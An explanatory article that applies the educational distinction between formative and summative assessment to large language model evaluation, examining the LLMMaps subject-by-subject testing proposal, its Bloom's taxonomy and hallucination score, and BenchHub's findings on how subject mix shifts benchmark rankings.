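# Using formative and summative assessment from education to evaluate large language models

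## Formative and summative assessment, and how language models are tested

Educational assessment means collecting evidence about what people have learned and drawing conclusions from it. Teachers and researchers distinguish between formative and summative uses of that evidence. In formative use, they use test results to improve the thing tested while it can still change, as when a teacher reteaches a topic after a poor quiz. In summative use, they use the results to judge what has been achieved, for a grade, a ranking or a decision, as when an examination board awards a certificate based on an exam.

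Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also have both needs. They test a model while building it to find out what to fix, and test it again at the end to decide whether to release it and to compare it with competing models. Some researchers have therefore borrowed ideas from education to design these tests. Applying those ideas is complicated because "formative" has had two meanings in education. It first described the evaluation of curricula, which other people revise, and only later the assessment of pupils, who can act on corrections themselves. Which parts of educational research apply to a language model depends on whether the model is more like a curriculum or a pupil.

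### Evaluating a curriculum

Around 1960, American curriculum projects were spending millions of dollars on new textbooks and teaching methods. Evaluators compared pupils on the new courses with pupils on the traditional ones, as they had always done. Some results were ambiguous, but Johnson and Dick (2012) recount in *Evaluation in Instructional Design* that many pupils on the new courses had learned very little, which evaluators found only after the textbooks were in print.

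In 1963 the psychologist Lee Cronbach wrote an essay on improving courses through evaluation. He argued that evaluation helps people decide what to change in a course, what to do about an individual pupil, and how good a school or teacher is. Measurement specialists had concentrated on pencil-and-paper tests that give each pupil a score, and had come to treat the rules for those tests as the rules for all evaluation. Cronbach thought some of those rules were poorly suited to improving courses. He thought timing mattered more, because evidence does more good while a course is still being developed than after its release, when developers are reluctant to reopen work they regard as finished.

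The philosopher Michael Scriven introduced the two terms in 1967, in a paper that acknowledged a debt to Cronbach and disagreed with him. For Scriven, evaluation always has the same goal, to establish how good something is, but it can play different roles. In its formative role it helps developers improve a curriculum, and in its summative role it helps administrators decide whether the finished curriculum is enough better than the alternatives to justify its cost. Scriven therefore described formative evaluation as "outcome evaluation of an intermediate stage" in a course's development. *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven's Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation* (Clinton and Hattie, 2024) quotes this phrase in its history of the dispute. The developers teach the half-finished course to some pupils, judge how good it is, as a buyer would judge the final version, and then revise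 it.

Formative evaluation is therefore no less strict than summative evaluation. In later work Scriven warned that careless formative evaluation makes mid-course corrections less accurate and may well send a project in the wrong direction. He also resisted Cronbach's preference for formative work over summative comparison. Parents and schools have to choose between reading programmes, so they need to know if one is half as effective as another at the same price.

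Despite their differences, both men describe a process in which developers treat pupils' test scores as evidence about the teaching materials and use them to change the course. The process isn't limited to schoolbooks. Scriven wrote that nearly all of the paper's considerations also apply to other kinds of evaluation. Clinton and Hattie list the levels of formative evaluation that Scriven later distinguished, which range from an author's own revisions, through criticism by colleagues and field trials, to full studies by outside experts. One level is a trial in which typical users work on their own in their usual surroundings, which software companies call beta testing.

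### From the curriculum to the pupil

The psychologist Benjamin Bloom applied the distinction to pupils in 1969. He proposed brief tests that give "feedback and correctives" at each stage of teaching, preferably kept separate from grading (quoted in Wiliam, 2006, *Formative Assessment*). In a 1971 handbook, Bloom and two colleagues made such tests part of mastery learning, a method that divides a course into units and tests pupils on each. In one later classroom that used the method, pupils had to score at least 90 per cent before moving on to the next task. Those who scored lower studied the topic further.

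The handbook credited Scriven with the term, but Scriven disliked how it came to be used, and Clinton and Hattie want educators to abandon the phrase "formative assessment". They seem unlikely to succeed, because both uses of the term are well established, so it makes sense to distinguish them. In the *curriculum sense*, evaluation is formative when developers use the results to change what they are making. In the *pupil sense*, assessment is formative when the results help a learner to learn.

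Assessment that is formative for pupils requires more than an accurate judgment of their work. Sadler (1989), in *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems*, observed that teachers often give pupils such judgments and the pupils still do not improve. To explain this, Sadler used the management scholar Arkalgud Ramaprasad's definition of feedback as information about the gap between an actual level and a reference level. Under this definition, the information counts as feedback only when somebody uses it to alter the gap. A mark that is only recorded in a register is what Sadler calls "dangling data", as is a grade too condensed for the pupil to know what to do about it.

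For the gap to close, according to Sadler, the learner has to

- have a concept of the standard to aim for,
- compare the present level of work with that standard, and
- take action that closes the gap at least in part.

All three have to hold at the same time, while the pupil is producing the work. A pupil whose essay comes back with the comment "needs a stronger argument" must have some idea of what a strong argument is, see that this one falls short, and have something to try instead. The aim is for pupils to learn to monitor their own work and need the teacher less. Sadler says the theory applies to work judged by weighing several criteria, such as essays or designs, and is less relevant where an answer is simply correct or incorrect.

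*Developing the theory of formative assessment* (Black and Wiliam, 2009) organizes similar ideas into a framework for classrooms. Teaching has to establish where the learner is going, where the learner is now, and how to get there, and the teacher, classmates and learner all have a part in each. Teachers make the goals and criteria clear, set tasks that show what pupils understand, and give feedback that moves them forward, while pupils help one another and take charge of their own learning. In this framework, practice is formative to the extent that people use evidence of achievement to decide what to do next, and their decisions are likely to be better, or at least better founded, than they would have been without it. Collecting evidence with the intention of using it is therefore not enough, but the decision need not succeed, since even a well-chosen step can fail.

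Unlike a pupil, a draft textbook doesn't need a concept of the standard or a repertoire of things to try, because its authors have both. If developers alter a model after reading its test results, their experiment therefore tests the curriculum sense of "formative". To test the pupil sense, an experimenter has to give the feedback to the model and see whether the model's own work improves.

### One quiz, several uses

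Wiliam argues that "formative" cannot be a property of an assessment, because people can use the same test, and even the same results, for either formative or summative purposes. It is therefore a mistake, in his view, to think of quizzes as formative and examinations as summative. The evaluation researcher Robert Stake compared formative assessment to the cook tasting the soup and summative assessment to the guests tasting it. The same tasting can also serve both purposes, as when a restaurant inspector's opinion is summative for readers of the guide and may be formative for the chef.

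Suppose a pupil named Maya takes a fractions quiz with four questions on equivalent fractions, four on adding fractions with different denominators, and four on multiplying. She gets eight of the twelve right. If the teacher enters 8 out of 12 in the end-of-term report, the use is summative. Her answers also show that she got every addition question wrong and all the others right. For 1/2 + 1/3 she wrote 2/5, adding the tops and adding the bottoms. The use is formative in the pupil sense if the teacher responds to this mistake by showing her with a drawing that 2/5 is less than the half she started with, going over common denominators, and setting two new additions.

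The quiz can also help evaluate the textbook. Suppose most pupils in ten trial schools write 2/5, and the textbook's writers revise the chapter on addition before publication. This is formative use in the curriculum sense, though Maya gains nothing from it because she has moved on to decimals. A year later, an education authority gives the same quiz, unchanged, to classes using this book and classes using a competitor's, and buys the book whose classes scored higher. This is summative use again, this time to judge a book.

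Bennett (2011), in *Formative assessment*, a critical review of the field, accepts that process matters but objects that a good process cannot make up for an unsuitable test. If all twelve questions had been on multiplication, they could not have shown the teacher that Maya had trouble with addition. A test designed to rank people can be poor at showing what to do next. An essay for teachers, *Why We Don't Talk About Summative and Formative Assessment*, objects that every school assessment should be both, because all of them involve a judgment about what a pupil can do and all of them ought to promote learning. This is a fair criticism of school policies that classify each test as one or the other, but it does not refute the distinction between formative and summative uses.

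The time between a test and the response to it also varies. Wiliam distinguishes short cycles (a few seconds to two days), medium cycles (one to four weeks) and long cycles (four weeks to a year or more). In a short cycle, a teacher might have the whole class answer a question by holding up lettered cards, then change the lesson based on the answers. In a long cycle, a school district might use last year's test scores to plan summer workshops for teachers, and the pupils who took the test may never benefit.

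### Does formative assessment help pupils?

Much of the enthusiasm for formative assessment rests on a number, and the number is an effect size. Researchers who compare a group of pupils taught in a new way with a group taught as usual compute it as

effect size = (mean score of the new group − mean score of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores spread around their average. Dividing by it puts tests with different scales on a common footing. If the comparison group averages 60 with a standard deviation of 10, a new group that averages 62 has an effect size of 0.2, and one that averages 67 has 0.7. With bell-shaped scores, an effect of 0.2 puts the average pupil in the new group ahead of about 58 per cent of the comparison group. An effect of 0.7 puts that pupil ahead of about 76 per cent.

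Advocates of formative assessment commonly claim effect sizes of 0.4 to 0.7 and credit Black and Wiliam's 1998 review, *Assessment and Classroom Learning*. Black and Wiliam started with 681 publications, judged about 250 important enough to read in full, and reported substantial gains in several studies. In one, 25 Portuguese teachers on a 20-week course trained their pupils to assess their own mathematics, mostly every day. The 8- and 9-year-olds among them gained about twice as much as a control group that spent the same time on mathematics. In another, American college students who took three algebra tests per chapter did better than those who took one, but the advantage was far smaller under an outstanding teacher. Black and Wiliam wondered whether the extra tests were formative, since that depended on whether anyone corrected anything as a result.

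The review did not, however, calculate an average effect. Bennett points to its section headed "No Meta Analysis", where the authors wrote that the underlying studies differed too much for a combined result to mean anything. (A meta-analysis pools the results of comparable studies into one figure.) The range of 0.4 to 0.7 appears in a short popular summary that the same authors published that year. Bennett found no source given for the range and calls it the educational equivalent of an urban legend. *Meta-Analytic Methodology and Conclusions about the Efficacy of Formative Assessment* (Briggs, Ruiz-Primo and colleagues, 2012) traces the values largely to a 1986 article on special education. Either way, the range does not estimate the effect in ordinary classrooms. Bennett notes that it would amount to roughly double what American children in the upper primary and lower secondary years normally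 gain in a school year.

Neal Kingston and Brooke Nash attempted a meta-analysis in 2011. Only 13 studies met their criteria, yielding 42 effect sizes with a median of 0.25 and a weighted average of 0.20. Paul Black then found that they had coded eight science studies as reading studies. A published *Erratum* (2015) gave new figures of 0.17 for mathematics, 0.19 for science and 0.32 for English, though the English figure came from only four effect sizes. The overall figure stayed at about 0.20.

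That figure is also uncertain. Briggs and colleagues object that Kingston and Nash included only studies that used the word "formative" or the phrase "assessment for learning", which excluded work on the same practices under other names. Kingston and Nash also missed at least two studies that met their own criteria, one with an effect of 0.88 and the other with effects of 0.63 in mathematics and −0.06 in biology. And they mixed effects that were adjusted for pupils' starting scores with effects that were not. In a randomised experiment with six pairs of teachers, this adjustment changed the average effect from −0.32 to −0.14. Briggs and colleagues conclude that considerable uncertainty remains, though they find a figure of about 0.2 plausible.

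Feedback can also do harm. Bennett cites a large 1996 meta-analysis by Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi, covering workplaces as well as schools, in which feedback had an average effect of 0.41 but 38 per cent of the individual effects were negative. Feedback helped much more on simple tasks than on complex ones, and the benefit did not transfer to other tasks. Bennett argues that formative assessment works only if the teacher correctly infers from the evidence what the pupil lacks and then chooses a change in teaching that remedies it.

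The research seems to support at most a small average benefit, with wide variation. Wiliam, an advocate of formative assessment, reads it as showing only modest effects for medium cycles, and suspects that this is partly because teachers were using summative tests for formative purposes. The convincing gains came where teachers changed what they did from day to day and minute to minute. All these figures concern pupils and their teachers, so they are not evidence that testing a product during its development improves it. That claim uses "formative" in the curriculum sense and needs its own evidence.

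### Three groups of evidence

Teachers use a wider range of evidence than answers to questions on paper, and it falls into three groups. *Written work* includes essays, reports and examination scripts. *Performance* is doing the task itself, such as carrying out an experiment, examining a patient or repairing an engine, while an assessor watches. *Presentation* is explaining work to an audience and, usually, answering its questions. Assessors often mark all three against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

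Sadler distinguishes products, such as an essay or a pot, from performances, such as a speech, a lesson or an interview with a patient. A product exists separately from its maker, who can revise it at leisure, and the finished article may show no trace of false starts or of the time it took. A performance happens once, in real time, so the learner has to make corrections during it. A recording helps with later analysis but is not the same as the performance.

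Another reason to collect more than one kind of evidence is that the ability a test is meant to measure, called the construct, cannot be observed directly. According to Bennett, a teacher can only make conjectures about what a pupil understands, and these gain support when the pupil behaves consistently across different sources, occasions and contexts. Validity is how far the evidence supports a given interpretation or use of a score. Because validity depends on the interpretation, a quiz can be valid evidence that Maya adds fractions wrongly but poor evidence that she is weak at mathematics.

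### How developers build and test a language model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it computes the probability of every possible next token. These probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, the numbers (typically billions) that determine the computation.

Training sets the model's weights, starting with pretraining. Software runs the model on existing text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Developers repeat this step over enormous quantities of web pages, books and computer code. Later training shapes the model for use. Developers may train it on examples of good answers, or on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. They may also have it attempt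 problems that software can check, and adjust the weights to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. Throughout training, they save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which they can test, compare with one another, or return to if the next stage of training damages the model.

An ordinary test run does not change a model's weights, whereas taking a test can itself strengthen a pupil's memory of the tested material, as Bennett notes. There are two main ways to act on a model's results. Developers can change its training, for instance by adding material on a weak topic, and produce new weights. This closely matches the curriculum sense of formative use. Alternatively, someone can put a correction into the conversation, where it becomes part of the text the model uses to compute its next answer. This is closer to Sadler's description of a learner who has received feedback, but the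 weights stay the same, so a new conversation without the correction starts from the same point as the old one.

Most testing relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring them. For a multiple-choice question, the rule may be just to match a letter. For computer code, software can run the program and check what it does. For long answers, a person or another model may apply a rubric. The published result is usually an average over all the items, which makes models easy to rank but, like Maya's 8 out of 12, doesn't show where the errors lie.

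A benchmark, like a quiz, can be used formatively or summatively. Suppose a team runs a mathematics benchmark on successive checkpoints, sees the score drop after a round of training on conversation, and adds more mathematics to the next round. The team is using the benchmark formatively. When it later announces the finished model's score on the same benchmark, it is using the benchmark summatively, but the score now comes from a test that influenced the model's training. A similar problem occurs in schools when scores on a familiar examination rise faster than learning does.

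Contamination threatens the score more directly. Developers gather vast amounts of training text from the internet, where benchmark items are also found, often with their answers. A model that has trained on an item may reproduce the answer without being able to solve a similar problem. A pupil who has seen an exam paper beforehand has a similar advantage, but the pupil normally knows it, whereas a developer may not know which items were in the training data. Searching the data for exact copies helps but misses paraphrases and translations. Contamination inflates the finished model's score in comparisons, and during development it can hide the weakness that the team is looking for.

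## LLMMaps: a 2023 proposal to test language models subject by subject

In *LLMMaps*, Puchert, Poonam and colleagues (2023), visualization researchers at Ulm University in Germany, proposed reporting a language model's test results by subject as well as in one average. Drawing on education, they chose between formative and summative assessment, considered which kinds of evidence of learning a language model can supply, and examined the model topic by topic, as a lecturer might test students on a course chapter by chapter. Stratified testing means sorting test items into topics and reporting a score for each, called a subfield score.

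Puchert and colleagues posted the first version of their LLMMaps paper in April 2023, about four months after ChatGPT's release. Their main worry was hallucination, in which a model produces false statements as fluently as true ones. A doctor who sees only a single accuracy figure for a medical benchmark can't tell which branches of medicine to be careful about.

### What the proposal takes from education

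Language models' knowledge was growing quickly and, to some extent, approaching that of humans, so Puchert and colleagues looked at how schools and universities assess what people know. They chose summative assessment for models, and their only reason was that it is concerned with learning outcomes. They do not discuss what formative assessment of a model would be.

LLMMaps takes three groups of evidence from a textbook on educational assessment: written work, performance and presentation. It counts correct answers to test questions as performance, and calls them the most obvious direct evidence of a model's learning. This is an odd use of "performance", which in education means doing the task itself. The paper sets written work aside because it is harder to rate. An essay mark mixes knowledge of the subject with the ability to produce text, which language models are very good at. The paper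 also leaves out presentation, without explaining why.

The third idea gives the paper its purpose. Universities assess students course by course, and often chapter by chapter, because people do well in some parts and badly in others. Puchert and colleagues expected models to be uneven in the same way.

The LLMMaps paper calls its approach summative, but its introduction recommends a formative use. Developers who find a weak subfield could collect more training data on it, or ask the people who rate the model's answers during training to check that subfield more critically or more often. The 2024 survey *Enhancing Trust in LLMs* also recommends LLMMaps for targeted improvement and for comparing models.

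The same test can be used both formatively and summatively, as Wiliam argued about quizzes, but the two uses need different evidence. Comparing finished models requires only accurate subfield scores. To improve a model, developers also need evidence that a low score in genetics, for example, comes from too little genetics in the training data, and that adding more would raise it. The paper tests neither claim. Although it compares the model with a pupil, its proposed use is formative only in the sense applied to a curriculum, where developers use test results to revise the material, because the model itself receives no feedback.

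### A syllabus written by ChatGPT

Testers need a list of topics to report scores by topic, but few benchmarks come with a suitable one. Some sort their questions into only five to ten topics. Others use so many narrow topics that a chart of them would be unreadable. The published questions from the US Multistate Bar Examination, a test for aspiring lawyers, came with difficulty ratings but no topics. Writing a list by hand takes time and expert knowledge, so Puchert and colleagues had ChatGPT do it.

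1. They asked ChatGPT for the "5-10 main topics" of the field that the benchmark covers.
2. For each topic, they asked it for the outline of a textbook. The chapters became the next level of the tree. A program removed the first and last chapters if they were merely an introduction and a conclusion.
3. They divided the chapters again in the same way, until the tree was three levels deep.
4. They had ChatGPT place every item in the subfield at the end of a branch that suited it best.

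The idea of using textbooks came from SciQ, a benchmark of school science questions based on real textbooks. Users can correct the tree at any step. In *Towards Ontology Construction with Language Models*, Funk, Hosemann and colleagues also built concept hierarchies by querying GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, and found it considerably helpful.

The model under test then answers the items. Each prompt contains three solved examples and one unsolved question, and the researchers start a new session each time so that earlier questions cannot influence the answer. They do not score the example questions. For models that can take in much less text than others, they shorten the examples or use fewer, so the models do not all work under the same conditions.

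The finished map looks like a mind map, with the subject in the middle and its subfields branching off to the left and right. In each subfield, a bar shows the model's accuracy and scattered dots show the number of questions, so readers can see when a score is based on too few questions to be reliable.

The share of subfields with no items was 51 per cent for PubMedQA (biomedical research questions), 30 per cent for MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams), 21 per cent for SciQ and 19 per cent for the bar questions. The maps leave these subfields out unless the user asks for them. This suits someone who wants to know how a model did on the benchmark, but the gaps may be the most useful part for someone planning what to test next.

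However, a subfield may be empty either because the benchmark lacks questions on an important topic or because ChatGPT listed a topic that doesn't belong in that benchmark. PubMedQA's questions come from published research, and there is no particular reason to expect research papers to be spread evenly over the chapters of imaginary textbooks. A topic missing from the tree is harder to notice, because ChatGPT has to put its questions in the nearest available subfield, where they affect that subfield's score.

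### Bloom's six levels

LLMMaps also sorts items by what they require the model to do, using Bloom's taxonomy, a classification that many teachers know. Benjamin Bloom, who later applied formative assessment to pupils, helped to run examinations at the University of Chicago in the 1940s. According to *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* (Krathwohl, 2002), he wanted universities to save work by sharing test items, for which they needed a common way to describe what each item measured. The group he assembled published the taxonomy in 1956. A 2001 revision, which Krathwohl helped to write, gave the six levels their present names and order. The definitions below are shortened from that revision, and the examples apply them to fractions.

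| Level | What the pupil does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Retrieves knowledge from memory | What do we call the bottom number of a fraction? |
| Understand | Works out the meaning of what is taught | Explain why 2/4 and 1/2 are the same amount. |
| Apply | Carries out a procedure in a given situation | Work out 1/2 + 1/3. |
| Analyse | Breaks material into parts and finds how they relate | Which quantities in this recipe problem matter, and how are they connected? |
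| Evaluate | Judges by criteria and standards | Could 2/5 be the right answer to 1/2 + 1/3? |
| Create | Puts elements together into something new | Write a word problem whose answer is 5/6. |

In the original version, each level required mastery of the ones below it. The revision relaxed this requirement because explaining an idea (Understand) can be harder than following a routine (Apply). According to Krathwohl, when educators sort their tests and course objectives by level, they nearly always find a heavy emphasis on recognizing and recalling information, although most regard the higher levels as more important goals.

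ChatGPT assigned the levels for LLMMaps, and the map shows the accuracy at each one in a pyramid below the tree. In the examples Puchert and colleagues give, defining photosynthesis counts as remembering, giving the causes of climate change as analysing, and designing an experiment on fertilizers as creating. But the level also depends on the learner, since a pupil who has memorized a list of the causes of climate change only has to remember it. A teacher usually knows what the class has covered, but with a model, contamination can turn a question at any level into a test of recall.

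People can agree fairly well on the levels when they work from the same rules. In *The retention benefits of cumulative versus non-cumulative midterms in introductory biology*, two raters independently gave the same level to 88 per cent of the exam questions. Agreement is poorer across courses. For *Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification*, Faraji, Molavi and colleagues (2026) collected 4,179 questions from five sources and trained programs to imitate the labels in one source at a time. The programs did much worse on the other four, which the researchers attribute to teachers labelling by their own goals and course content. They also tested GPT-5. Given only the question, it scored between 0.71 and 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement with the labels. With examples and typical verbs chosen by experts for each source, it scored between 0.76 and 0.84. The 2023 ChatGPT used in LLMMaps was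 a far weaker model, so its labels probably contained more errors than GPT-5's, and the LLMMaps paper reports no check of them.

The format of the items is another obstacle. Multiple-choice questions that require evaluation or creation are hard to write. *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains* gives this as its reason for expecting most questions in a medical school exam to stay within the first three levels. LLMMaps relies on items with a known correct answer, so it has few good questions for the top of its pyramid. The fertilizer experiment, for instance, has no single right answer.

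Popular benchmarks have the same gap. Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *LLMs meet Bloom's Taxonomy*, sorted 43 benchmark tasks by Bloom's level and found one at Remember, 11 at Understand, 15 at Apply, 16 at Analyse, and none at Evaluate or Create. GPT-4 scored 0.99, 0.89, 0.93 and 0.76 on the four levels with tasks. Huber and Niklaus conclude that models are weaker at higher-order thinking, but they have little evidence for this. The only Remember task asks the model to count the objects in a list, which barely tests memory, and the two people who assigned the levels had no training in education.

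Differences in a model's scores between subjects can also reflect the level of the questions. *Relationships between Bloom's taxonomy, judges' estimation of item difficulty and psychometric properties* describes a medical test of 119 items in which more than half of the questions on surgery and on paediatrics were at a high level, while most of those on public health were at a low one. If a model does worse on the surgery questions than on the public health ones, it may know less surgery, or it may have trouble with high-level questions in every subject. To tell which, testers need a score for each combination of subject and level. LLMMaps reports scores by subject and by level separately, and most benchmarks would not have enough items to cover every level in each of several hundred subfields.

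### What the maps showed

The main example is ChatGPT's performance on 997 questions from PubMedQA. Each question asks whether the abstract of a published study supports an answer of yes, no or maybe to the study's research question. ChatGPT's accuracy ranged from 59 to 78 per cent across the fields at the top level of the tree. Puchert and colleagues single out genetics, regenerative medicine and infectious diseases as most in need of improvement. But PubMedQA supplies the text that the model has to interpret, so a low score in genetics could reflect poor knowledge of genes or, just as easily, poor reading of statistical results, which more training data on genetics would not improve.

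On SciQ, ChatGPT had the best overall score of the models compared, but not the best score in every subject. In physics, the older GPT-3 had a higher average score and equalled or beat ChatGPT in all but one of the subfields directly under physics. An overall ranking would not have shown this. Some models also had perfect scores in small subfields such as astronomy, but LLMMaps rightly treats these scores with caution because the subfields contained very few questions.

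Puchert and colleagues made another map from published results for five models on four benchmarks of factual knowledge. All five did badly on questions about particular people, such as where someone was born or who wrote a book. GPT-NeoX-20B came first on one multiple-choice benchmark and second on another, but did less well relative to the other models on the two that required written answers. The researchers suggest that the question format caused this. If so, some of the differences on such a map reflect the format of the questions rather than what the models know.

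Question format still greatly affects accuracy. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave fourteen models medical questions with and without the answer choices. Average accuracy fell from 82.3 per cent with the choices to 50.9 per cent without them.

ChatGPT's 2023 scores on PubMedQA are now only of historical interest. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) describes the benchmark as near its ceiling and no longer useful for separating leading models. The best of Nananukul and Kejriwal's fourteen models scored 81.6 per cent. In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) report 78.2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and 78.0 per cent for a single human annotator. The ceiling is well below 100 per cent partly because experts disagree about what some abstracts show.

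A map of subjects could easily hide a pattern in the remaining errors. GPT-6 Sol correctly answered only about a quarter of the 55 questions whose answer was "maybe". It is weak at recognizing inconclusive evidence, and if inconclusive studies occur in every branch of medicine, this weakness will slightly lower every subfield score without making any one stand out.

Subject breakdowns can still reveal large differences elsewhere. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025), the small model GPT-4o-mini answered 72.7 per cent of questions correctly in rheumatology and 43.4 per cent in wound care. It also answered nearly 80 per cent correctly when the findings came from reviews with more than 100 citations, and about 50 per cent when the reviews had fewer than ten. Part of the difference between specialties may therefore come from how often other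 texts discuss their research, which would be useful for a developer to know but can't be learned from the subfield scores alone.

### A score for hallucination

The maps can display extra information, which Puchert and colleagues demonstrate with a hallucination score. They have the model rate the difficulty of each question from 1 to 5, then compare these ratings with its accuracy. If the ratings reflect the model's abilities, its accuracy should be highest on the questions it rated easy and lowest on those it rated hard. Wrong answers to questions it rated easy suggest that it is confident but mistaken.

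Let x₁ be the model's average accuracy on the questions it rated easiest, and so on up to x₅ for the hardest. The score looks only at whether accuracy rises or falls from each level to the next. A rise counts as +1, a fall as −1 and a tie as 0:

s = [sign(x₂ − x₁) + sign(x₃ − x₂) + sign(x₄ − x₃) + sign(x₅ − x₄)] ÷ 4

Five levels have four steps between them. (The sum printed in the paper has a fifth term, which would need a sixth level, so this is presumably a slip.) The result lies between −1, when accuracy falls at every step as it should, and +1, when it rises at every step. The researchers then rescale it to run from 0, for no hallucination, to 1, for the maximum:

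hallucination score = (s + 1) ÷ 2

ChatGPT's score on PubMedQA was 0.25, which they interpret as a strong misconception about its own abilities. The arithmetic suggests something milder. On the rescaled range, 0.25 means s = −0.5. Without ties, four steps can add up to −2 only if three of them are falls and one is a rise. Accuracies of 85, 80, 82, 70 and 60 per cent would give this result, because the only step in the wrong direction is the one from 80 to 82. With no ties, 0.25 is in fact the lowest score above zero. (Two falls and two exact ties would also produce it, but exact ties are unlikely with 997 questions.)

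The formula also leaves out the size of each step and the model's overall accuracy. A model with accuracies of 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 per cent gets the best possible score of 0, while one with 95, 96, 97, 98 and 99 per cent gets the worst, 1. Puchert and colleagues say they offer the score only to demonstrate the visualization and would be happy for specialists to replace it with a better measure.

Individual subfields gave more striking examples. On ethics and responsible conduct in medical imaging research, ChatGPT rated every question as very easy and got all of them wrong. In innate immunity, it rated the questions as difficult or very difficult and got them all right. Both results may come from a handful of questions. On the bar exam, ChatGPT's overall score showed no hallucination, and neither did its score in torts (the law of civil wrongs), but its hallucination scores were high in criminal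 law and civil procedure.

A more direct method is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct, then compare its stated confidence with its accuracy. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho did this with GPT-6 Sol on PubMedQA. Its average confidence in the answers it chose was 92 per cent, about 14 percentage points above its accuracy. They also gave it 162 exam questions whose correct answer was "I don't know or cannot answer", and it chose that answer for only 8.6 per cent of them. Unlike the LLMMaps score, these figures show how far the model's confidence exceeds its accuracy.

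### What doctors and developers thought of the maps

Puchert and colleagues interviewed two small groups of potential users. The first was three medical researchers, from radiology, nuclear medicine and medical radiation physics, with 11 to 27 years of experience. They looked at the map of ChatGPT on PubMedQA, which none of them had heard of. After less than a minute of explanation, they could read the map and compare subfields, and each looked first at their own area of research. They also noticed from the dots that few questions were about ethics.

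When the interviewers asked what was missing, the researchers named orthopaedics, dermatology, ophthalmology and internal medicine, which were absent or poorly represented. They also questioned where the tree placed computed tomography, but after some discussion accepted it as one valid arrangement. A missing specialty should surely count as an error in a test of medical knowledge, yet the paper says elsewhere that experts could find no errors in its trees.

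The three suggested using the departments of a university hospital as the list of topics. Puchert and colleagues then asked ChatGPT which departments such a hospital should have, and it listed 17, including all four missing specialties. They took this as evidence that models can produce good trees with the right prompt, and recommended publishing the prompt along with the tree. It also means that gaps in ChatGPT's medical knowledge did not cause the omissions in its first tree. The same model divided the subject differently in response to two reasonable questions, and each division would have yielded different subfield scores from the same answers.

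The second group, four academic researchers who had worked with language models for one or two years, looked at maps of SciQ results in individual interviews. All four said the maps gave them more information than a single accuracy figure and would help them decide when to trust a model. Three mentioned the number of questions as a reason for trust in some subfields and caution in others. One wanted the usual bar chart as well, because the maps took longer to understand. In response, the designers added overall scores.

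All four preferred to see the empty subfields, because these show what the benchmark leaves untested, but found large maps easier to read without them. Asked whether the maps would help them identify gaps and biases in a model's knowledge, two said yes, one wanted more questions per subfield, and one thought it was hard to say without knowing the training data.

Puchert and colleagues conclude that LLMMaps helps developers improve their models, but the interviews do not show this. The interviewers asked people whether they understood and liked the maps, and none of the four researchers used one to change a model.

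## BenchHub: how the mix of subjects changes scores and rankings

A model's average score on a benchmark depends partly on how many questions there are in each subject. Suppose model A answers 90 per cent of biology questions and 60 per cent of law questions correctly, while model B scores 70 per cent in biology and 80 per cent in law. Each model's average is the sum of its subject scores, each multiplied by that subject's share of the questions.

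| Mix of questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% biology, 20% law | 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84 | 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 80 = 72 |
| 20% biology, 80% law | 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 60 = 66 | 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 80 = 78 |

A beats B by 12 points on the first test and loses by 12 on the second, though neither model has changed. With equal numbers of biology and law questions, both would score 75. The mix of questions can reverse the ranking only because each model is better at a different subject.

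*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) examines how much the mix of subjects affects the scores and rankings of real models. It introduces BenchHub, which collects items from many benchmarks and labels them all with one set of subjects. LLMMaps instead used a separate tree of topics for each benchmark.

### One set of labels for 54 benchmarks

BenchHub contains about 839,000 items in ten languages, mainly English and Korean. When its developers add a benchmark, a language model converts the items to a common format. It then uses the benchmark's documentation to record the task type, the answer format and whether the model under test needs tools such as a web browser. A smaller model, which the developers trained for this, labels each item by subject, by skill (knowledge, reasoning or value judgment) and by whether it concerns a particular culture. There are six broad subjects and 64 narrower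 ones, and an item can belong to several. Users can then collect all the law questions from every benchmark, for instance, and build a test with the mix they want.

According to the labels, about 65 per cent of the English items fall outside their benchmark's stated subjects. For example, ToolBench, a test of using software tools, includes items that require knowledge of old basketball rosters. Benchmarks with similar aims also differ in their mix of subjects. Humanities and social science make up more than half of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic subjects, but only about a quarter of the questions in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models' answers. The Korean counterpart of MMLU is 76 per cent science, technology and mathematics, so a model that scores lower on it than on the English test may be weak in either Korean or science.

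The labelling model chose the right subject for 87 per cent of items in a check against existing labels. To see whether the errors matter, the researchers corrupted up to 30 per cent of the labels. The rankings within each subject hardly changed, but fewer pairs of models swapped places from one subject to another, presumably because wrong labels put items from different subjects together. If so, labelling errors make BenchHub understate the differences between subjects.

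Combining benchmarks also reduces the effect of contamination. The researchers trained a small model on test questions from the mathematics benchmark MATH, and it came first of five models on that benchmark with 84 per cent. On a BenchHub set drawn from nine mathematics benchmarks, it scored 22 per cent and came fourth.

### What happened to the rankings

For the main experiment, the researchers tested 15 freely downloadable models with roughly 4 to 80 billion weights. From the results, they drew 100 samples of 1,000 items for each of four mixes: one random, one stratified by subject, one matching the subject mix of Chatbot Arena, and one matching that of MixEval, another general benchmark. On average, a model's accuracy differed between its best and worst mix by 3.4 percentage points in English and about 5 in Korean. The largest differences were about 5 points in English and 7 in Korean.

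The researchers also compared each model's 100 ranks under one mix with its 100 ranks under another. Four mixes form six pairs, so 15 models give 90 comparisons in each language. The ranks differed significantly in 48 of the 90 comparisons in English (53.3 per cent) and 49 in Korean (54.4 per cent).

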